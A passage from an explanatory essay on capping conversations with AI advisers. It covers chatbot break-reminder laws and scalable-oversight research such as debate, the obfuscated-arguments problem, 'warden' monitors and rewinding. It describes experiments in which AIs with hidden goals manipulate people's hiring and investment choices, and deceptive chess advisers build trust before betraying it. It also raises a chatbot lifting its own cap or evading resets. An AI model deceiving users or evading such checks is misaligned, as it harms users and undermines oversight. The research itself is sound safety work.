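Other states have followed. Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026) counted 11 states with chatbot laws by June 2026. New York and Washington require a reminder every three hours, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that Oregon's law takes effect on the same day as Washington's, and that Idaho's and Nebraska's follow on 1 July 2027.

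California has since moved from reminders towards limits. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills to protect children online that include limits on chatbot sessions, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*.

China's measures, which five government agencies issued in April 2026, go further than the American laws on reminders. The law firm City-Yuwa translated them into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and they need a parent's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14. When a user asks to leave, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not try to keep them talking.

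English summaries of China's rules differ on who gets the two-hour reminder. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists it among the duties towards users who show signs of dependence. In the full text of the rules, the reminder applies to everyone, and those users get a separate pop-up telling them that an AI generated the content. Just Security also reads the reminder as applying regardless of age.

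The Chinese measures also prohibit manipulation directly. Providers may not use psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful rights and interests. They also may not make it a goal of the service to control users' psychology or make them dependent. Officials have to recognise manipulation to enforce these rules, a difficulty that caps are supposed to avoid. An adviser that misled someone into giving up meat might not break the first rule, because it is hard to say which lawful interest the person has lost. The fines are small for a large company, at up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or twice that if someone's life or health suffers. However, officials can also order a provider to stop the service.

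The rules in the table do little for an adult who asks an ordinary assistant about eating meat. The Chinese measures exempt services that answer factual questions or help with work, as long as they don't involve continuing emotional interaction. SB 243's reminders are for minors. None of the rules would make an adult stop talking to an AI companion, however long the conversation lasted.

### What a reminder can change

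A break reminder doesn't remove any of the adviser's messages, and it comes late. In the large political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Someone could have 20 such conversations before a three-hour reminder appeared, or 13 before a two-hour one.

Telling people they are talking to an AI may not make them more careful. In the experiment about whether to push a stranger off a bridge, ChatGPT's advice swayed people who knew it came from ChatGPT. A notice might do more for someone who has started to think of a companion chatbot as a person, the case the lawmakers had in mind.

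The break itself seems more promising. Away from the screen, a person might think of an objection or ask a friend. But OpenAI's announcements give no figures on how many people take the breaks or whether they reason better afterwards. Under SB 243, operators must report each year from July 2027 how often they referred users to crisis services and their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts, but they don't have to report anything about breaks. In China, providers' safety assessments have to cover how long people use a service, so regulators there could at least find out whether people use it less.

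Shorter sessions wouldn't prove that people's judgment had improved. To test that, researchers could randomly give some people break reminders and have the chatbot make some false claims to everyone about a topic such as how animals are farmed. They could then compare how many of those claims each group noticed or looked up. A third group, whose sessions ended automatically after the same amount of time, would show whether a forced stop works better than a suggestion.

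The Chinese measures let a provider give the break reminder either in a pop-up or in the conversation. An adviser that writes its own reminder can use it to build attachment, for instance by telling the person how much it will look forward to their return. It can't do this with a fixed text that appears outside the conversation.

Reminders could harm lonely people. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot because they have nobody else probably knows that it isn't human. Being told so every three hours may only make them feel more alone, or ashamed of needing the chatbot. A break also helps less if they have nobody to talk to during it. The people most likely to reach the three-hour mark may therefore be those the reminder suits least. These are reasons to test reminders on lonely users separately, since an average across all users could hide the harm.

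A hard stop carries a more obvious risk. OpenAI has published an example of how it wants ChatGPT to answer someone who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. In the example, ChatGPT says that this can't happen, suggests calming exercises, encourages the person to contact a friend or a professional, and then asks them to keep talking. A turn limit could cut the person off at that point. A sensible cap would need an exception for emergencies, but a chatbot that could declare an emergency itself could lift its own cap.

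A timer is a crude way to find harmful conversations because it treats three hours of help with a tax return the same as three hours of pressure to cut off a relative. The Chinese measures add a pop-up for users who show signs of dependence. This is better targeted, but it requires the provider to detect dependence, and a provider that profits from long sessions has little reason to look for it carefully.

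### New sessions, other services and memory

Users can easily get around a per-session limit by starting a new session. Under Microsoft's original rules, a person could have ten five-turn sessions in a day. Only the daily cap limited the total, and it still allowed about 1,500 turns a month.

Clearing a chatbot's record between sessions doesn't fully separate them, because the person is still influenced by the earlier conversation. Suppose a chatbot uses a slanted choice of studies to convince someone, over five turns, that fish feel no pain. In the next session, the person writes, "Given that fish feel no pain, is it all right to eat them?" The chatbot no longer has a record of the earlier conversation, so if it treats the premise as the person's own considered view, it may not challenge it.

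This kind of reset hinders honest advisers because the person summing up the earlier discussion will probably leave out the parts they found least convincing. An adviser that could see the earlier exchange might point out what was missing.

People can also switch to another service. A teenager who reaches a two-hour limit on one companion app can spend the next two hours on another, unless the law covers both and someone adds up the time. But switching may help people's judgment. A second model might disagree with the first, as models did when researchers asked them about the treatment of animals, and the person would then see that the answer isn't obvious. A cap could therefore do people more good if it leads them to consult a second model than if it leads them to stop for the night, provided the two models don't share the same slant.

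Memory weakens a session cap further. If an adviser remembers what moved someone yesterday, it can continue from there today, and the five-turn limit only determines how often it has to pause. The limit then can't serve as the reset in Oberman's model, which also requires the person's reliance to return to zero. OpenAI announced controls that let parents switch off memory and chat history for a teenager's account, which would restore some of the separation between sessions. But the same memory can help a chatbot recognise a person in danger. The safety summaries suggest a compromise where the system keeps a few facts for a narrow purpose and forgets the rest. So far OpenAI has built them for suicide, self-harm and violence, where it is fairly clear which facts matter. For a moral question, somebody would have to decide whether the adviser needs a fact such as "was upset by a description of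 a slaughterhouse" to be considerate, or could use it to push the person towards a verdict.

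## What people cannot check when they cannot ask back

A turn limit cuts off the person's questions along with the adviser's answers. Suppose an adviser mentions that harvesting crops kills animals. The person could ask whether eating meat avoids those deaths, and often it doesn't, because livestock eat crops too. Someone who runs out of turns before asking may wrongly assume that meat avoids those deaths, even though the adviser's statement was true.

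The case for caps depends on honest help needing less room than manipulation. In the courtroom example, honest help needed more room, but the judge couldn't question the report. Researchers who study debate look at what a judge gains from further exchanges.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge who knows much less than they do. Each system states an answer, they take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks the system that said the most useful true things. Each system tries only to win. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

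### What each further statement adds

Irving and colleagues give the example of a person deciding where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The person's best guess changes with every message, so a fixed turn limit can favor whoever speaks last. They would choose Alaska after three messages and Bali after four. For this reason, Irving and colleagues end the debate when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels sure.

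To see how much further statements could add, they replace the judge with a computer program that has time only for short calculations, and they let the debaters be as clever as they like. The longer the debate, the harder the questions this judge can settle:

| Statements | What the judge can settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Questions it can work out alone (P) | Is 89 × 97 equal to 8,633? |
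| 1 | Questions where a "yes" has a short proof (NP) | Does 8,633 have a factor between 50 and 90? |
| 2 | Whether some option survives every objection | Is there a destination that nobody can improve on? |
| Many | Questions that need only moderate memory (PSPACE) | Does the first player win at Go if the number of moves is limited? |

NP is the class of questions for which a "yes" has a proof that is quick to check, even if the proof is hard to find. Finding the factor 89 takes a search, but checking it takes one division. PSPACE is the class of questions a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. "Quick" and "moderate" mean that the time or memory grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy, since they don't expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

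Counting prime numbers shows how a debate narrows the search for a lie. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. Since her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong. Bob points to it, and she has to split that half in the same way.

| Round | Numbers in dispute | Primes Alice claims | Actual primes |
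|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 14 and 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to confirm that Alice's numbers add up and, at the end, that 15 is 3 × 5. If the debate had stopped after two rounds, the judge would have had four numbers to test, and with no rounds, the judge would have had to test all 16. Narrowing a range of about a million numbers to one takes 20 rounds. If Alice tells the truth, Bob has no false half to point to.

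Who chooses the information can matter as much as how much of it there is. Irving and colleagues trained a program to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels and used it as a judge. With six random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. They then had an honest program and a lying one take turns choosing the pixels. The honest program won on 88.9% of the images, even though it had to beat all nine possible lies. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. In these tests, the liar had to name its false digit in advance. When it could change its answer, the honest program won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels. Someone questioning an adviser could likewise make the adviser commit to a position before asking anything.

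### How little the judge has to read

A human judge can have very little to do even when the debaters write a great deal. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) consider an AI that drafts a long contract in which one misplaced comma could cost millions. A second AI looks for mistakes, and a human reads only the disputed passage. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a fixed number of human judgments is enough however long the document is. The main assumption is that the AI can write out its reasoning in a form that people could check in full, given enough time.

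Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits. Their method is a form of cross-examination, an idea that came out of research at OpenAI in 2019, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. Alice writes down the result of every step in a calculation. Bob points to a step that doesn't follow. The judge reads which step Bob means, then the result of that step and the two earlier results it depends on. For a calculation with $s$ steps, this takes at most

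$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits, which is about 23 for a million steps and 33 for a billion. The judge can't do much better, because any answer that depends on all $n$ bits of a question requires reading at least $\log_2 n$ bits.

Twenty-three bits is less than the 27 that Christiano considers probably safe, so in theory a low-bandwidth overseer could judge a debate about a million-step calculation. But Alice still has to write out all million steps, and Bob has to read them. The method might therefore still work with a cap on what reaches the person, but it would not work with a cap on what the two AI systems can say to each other.

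The steps in these proofs are also much smaller than those in an ordinary argument. Each one combines two bits into a third by a fixed rule. The step from "injured fish stop feeding" to "fish feel pain" takes far more than three bits to state, and no fixed rule determines whether the second claim follows from the first.

### When honesty fails to win

A dishonest debater can quickly produce a long argument with a flaw hidden in it. An honest opponent may know that the conclusion is false without being able to find the flaw, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. Finding the flaw may take far longer than hiding it did.

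*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Suppose people will accept a claim if most of the 99 papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 are correct and support it, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 must be wrong. With 17 wrong papers, Bob has about a 96% chance of finding one by checking ten of the 66 at random.

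Now suppose Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. One wrong paper would be enough to overturn it. If exactly one of the 50 is wrong, Bob has only a 20% chance of finding it by checking ten at random, and he has to check all 50 to be sure.

Li and colleagues therefore let Bob object that Alice's claim depends too heavily on small details, and she loses if he can show this. With this rule, honesty is the best strategy for both sides, as long as the question has an argument that doesn't depend on small errors. They also prove that no method can do fundamentally better without knowing more about how human judgments work.

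Under this rule, if exactly 50 papers support the claim, Alice is right but still loses unless she can find a more robust argument. The verdict of someone torn about eating meat may likewise depend on a single consideration. An adviser would then be more honest to say that the question is too close to settle. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward debaters who admit this, but only if they can defend the admission. Otherwise every debate could end with both sides saying they don't know.

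Debate may also fail because of the judge. Irving and colleagues worry that if one debater opens with a false claim the judge already believes, the other may be unable to change the judge's mind. They write that someone could easily believe debate works for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They suggest testing debate on a subject where people tend to be biased, to see whether the bias shrinks as the debate lengthens from one step to two or three.

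Even a debate that ends with the right verdict can leave room for manipulation. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that many true arguments can support the same verdict. A debater can affect what the judge believes about other things by choosing which of these arguments to use and how to frame and order them. For example, an adviser could correctly argue that fish feel pain while picking examples that put the listener off dairy as well. In a model of debate that Holland and colleagues study, the amount of information a debater can slip in this way grows with the number of rounds.

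### Debates in front of human judges

The first experiments with people used very short debates. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text wrote one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Seeing both arguments did not help people who hadn't read the full text pick the right answer.

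The same group then added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). People still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

Longer debates gave better results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), two people who knew a text argued for opposite answers, and the judge was right 84% of the time. In "consultancy", where a single expert argues for one answer that may be wrong, judges were right 74% of the time with human consultants, and dishonest consultants often deceived them. Debate had no advantage over consultancy when AI systems did the arguing, possibly because AI systems of the time argued so badly for wrong answers that judges could spot the errors without an opponent's help.

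More recent AI systems seem to make debate more useful. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people to judge factual claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI systems. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single AI consultant lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people who started with mainstream beliefs, the consultant lowered accuracy more, from 63.4% to 55.9%. The consultant also tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

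| Who argued, and about what | Judge's accuracy with two opposed advisers | With one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People, about a text | 84% | 74% |
| AI systems, about a text | 78% | 80% |
| AI systems, about COVID-19 claims | 70.1% | 60.0% |

The experiments differ in more than the number of turns, so they don't establish that one or two turns are too few or that more turns fix the problem. Parrish and colleagues compared showing people a debate with showing them no arguments, while the two later experiments compared debate with a single unreliable adviser. Debate could easily beat a misleading adviser and still be no better than showing people no arguments. The judges' skill also mattered a great deal. In the 2023 experiment, the two best judges got all 36 of their human debates right. To isolate the effect of turns, researchers would have to stop otherwise identical debates after a randomly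 chosen number of rounds.

Experiments with AI judges support the same conclusion but are even less like the situation of a person seeking advice. Li and colleagues summarise several of these experiments as some evidence that debate helps certain limited models check other models' work.

### Warnings need room too

A person could have a helper, instead of an opponent, who watches the conversation and speaks up when something looks wrong. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested this with 120 people. Each person made four decisions, such as which candidate to hire or which fund to invest in, after talking to an AI. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to choose the weaker candidate. The AIs with hidden goals were instructed to keep each reply to two to four sentences, so the study also incidentally tested short messages.

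Without protection, people did what the adversary wanted 65.4% of the time. Other participants had a "warden", a second, weaker AI model that read the conversation and sent them private warnings but couldn't block anything. They did what the adversary wanted 30.4% of the time. The warden helped most with the investment, where the adversary's success rate was 45 points lower, and least with hiring, where it was 19 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

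The warden also raised false alarms. When the AI was honest, people with a warden were 8.6 points less likely to make the right decision. In the hiring task, the warden often flagged an ordinary discussion of two candidates as pressure. In the investment task, it flagged honest advice about the best average return as possible manipulation. Some false alarms did little harm. People who became wary of giving an honest coding assistant access to a folder usually offered it the specific files instead.

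If every wrong decision is equally bad, the experiment's figures imply that such a warden does more good than harm only when more than about one adviser in five is an adversary, since $8.6/(8.6+35.0)$ is about 0.2.

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which AI models replaced the people. The warden cut the adversary's success rate from 34.7% to 12.3% but made the right decision 14.8 points less likely when the adviser was honest. By the same calculation, the warden is worthwhile in these simulations only if at least about two in five advisers are adversaries. More capable wardens did only slightly better, with adversaries succeeding 13.5% of the time when the warden was weakest and 10.8% when it was as capable as the adversary.

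The simulations also compared two kinds of warning. In one version, the warden could send only a fixed notice that the conversation was risky. In the other, it could explain the problem in two or three sentences and suggest what to do. The adversary's success rate was 23 percentage points lower with the explanations. A fixed notice takes a bit or two, while a few sentences take several hundred, so a cap tight enough to satisfy Christiano would allow the notice but block the explanation.

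People may not need the explanations as much as the models did. The simulated people followed the warden's advice much more closely than real people did, and Wachowiak and colleagues haven't yet repeated the comparison with human participants. But an explanation lets people check the warden's claim, for example that an adviser is asking for access to all their personal files. If they see only a red light, they have to either trust the warden or ignore it, the same choice they had with the adviser.

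### Testing advice through chess

Chess is useful for studying advice from a much stronger mind because computers already play far better than people and a game has a clear winner. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposes giving a player an AI adviser whose goal is either to make them win or to make them lose. The player knows the odds of getting each kind but not which kind they have. The odds are bad enough that always following the advice would be worse than always ignoring it.

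Researchers could then vary the cap by letting the adviser name one move, name several, or explain its suggestions, and by allowing or forbidding questions from the player. To see whether the advice has any influence, they would have the player choose a move before hearing it, then either keep that move or switch to a suggested one. Miller and colleagues would also look for how low the chance of a friendly adviser must be before players ignore the advice. If good players ignored any adviser with less than a 40% chance of being friendly, that would be a worse result for oracles than a 20% threshold.

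They expect even a friendly adviser to have trouble, because the best move may look strange to the player and a hostile adviser can say anything a friendly one can. The friendly adviser may therefore have to recommend a weaker move that the player can understand.

Even a little advice can be enough for a player who doesn't need convincing. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026), a strong chess program suggested a few moves per game to a weaker one. The weaker program's average score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5, rose from 0.51 to as much as 0.71 with one well-chosen move and to 0.82 with two. In a position with about 32 legal moves, each suggestion carries about five bits, plus a few more for the choice of when to give it. This is good evidence that a narrow channel can carry honest help. But the weaker program didn't have to judge whether the advice was honest, and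 a hostile adviser could use the same five bits to suggest a blunder that loses the game.

*Deception Chess* describes the first of two games that Zane organised to try the idea on a small scale. A player called Alex faced a chess program and was advised by three people, one of whom was honest and two of whom wanted him to lose. They talked for about two and a half hours. Alex won, but at the end he thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser.

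This liar had mostly given good advice to build trust and was waiting for a chance to betray Alex. The program played so badly that the chance never came. At one point, the liar made up a worry that Alex's queen might get trapped, to steer Alex away from the move everyone thought was best. The worry turned out to be correct, so that move was a mistake, and the honest adviser had supported it. Later, the honest adviser suggested a sacrifice that would have won easily, but it looked too suspicious for anyone to accept.

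Alex compared the suggested moves rather than trying to work out who was lying. He avoided risky positions and took agreement among all three advisers as a good sign. He found judging moves much easier than thinking of them. This suggests that a person can benefit from untrustworthy advice if they know enough to compare the options.

In the second game, the player was a beginner and the advisers were much stronger than he was. They could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead with him, so they argued from general principles, which the liars could do as convincingly as the honest adviser. Near the end, the honest adviser insisted that a capture was a terrible blunder, but time was running out, and the player made it anyway and lost. Two games prove very little, and the beginner also had trouble with chess notation. Still, his loss shows how a time limit can hurt an honest adviser more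 than a dishonest one, since the liar only needed him to make one tempting move, while the honest adviser had to explain why it was bad.

People can still be misled when they can ask questions. In an informal chess puzzle posted online, a player questioned two advisers, one honest and one deceptive, and became about 75% confident in the deceptive one. He chose a move that was a blunder because, although he had asked several sensible questions, he hadn't asked about the opponent's reply that refuted it.

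### Widening the channel only for checking

Someone who favours caps could accept all this and relax them only where that helps people check what they hear. For example, the adviser could get one short message to make its case, and the person could then ask unlimited questions about it. But every answer gives the adviser another chance to persuade. If asked which studies show that fish feel pain, it can name the studies and add a harrowing detail from each. Restricting its answers to exact quotations would stop it from adding anything of its own, but in Ought's film-review experiments, well-chosen quotations were sometimes enough to mislead.

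A more promising idea is to let the person ask more questions while giving the adviser less information. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) relies on saving an AI system's state and restoring it later. After the system has committed to an answer, the person asks a question, restores the saved state and asks the next one. The system has no record of the other questions, so it can't adjust its answers to fit together. Police question witnesses separately for a similar reason. In a test with a program as the judge, checking a calculation that relied on up to 67 million judgments took only about 76 of them.

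Rewinding works only if changing a small share of the judgments would not change the answer, which is much like the condition Li and colleagues need. It also fails if the system can store information somewhere the reset doesn't erase. It doesn't limit how much the person reads, since they still see all 76 answers.

The other suggestion is to allow long exchanges only between opposed advisers. Debate theory supports this, because the two systems can write millions of words while the person reads a few bits. So does the COVID-19 experiment, in which people did better with two opposed AI systems than with one. But as Guan and colleagues point out, debate assumes that one of the systems is truthful. Two advisers with similar training may share a blind spot about animals, and then neither will raise the point the person needs to hear.

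Opposed advisers are most useful when the dispute ends in something a person can check, as the argument over primes ended with the number 15. More exchanges should help the honest side on the checkable parts of the meat question, such as how much grain a chicken eats, but they won't settle how much the chicken's suffering matters.

Debate also saves time by leaving out most of the reasons. In Irving and colleagues' version, each debate follows a single line of argument, and a debater who switches to another one loses. Alice can't answer an objection to Bali by suggesting Hawaii, even if Hawaii is the best choice. The full reason for a verdict is the whole tree of arguments and replies, which is too large for anyone to read. A person who only needs the right answer can skip the rest of the tree, but someone who wants to understand why eating meat is or isn't wrong has to explore more of it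 and will need to ask questions along the way.
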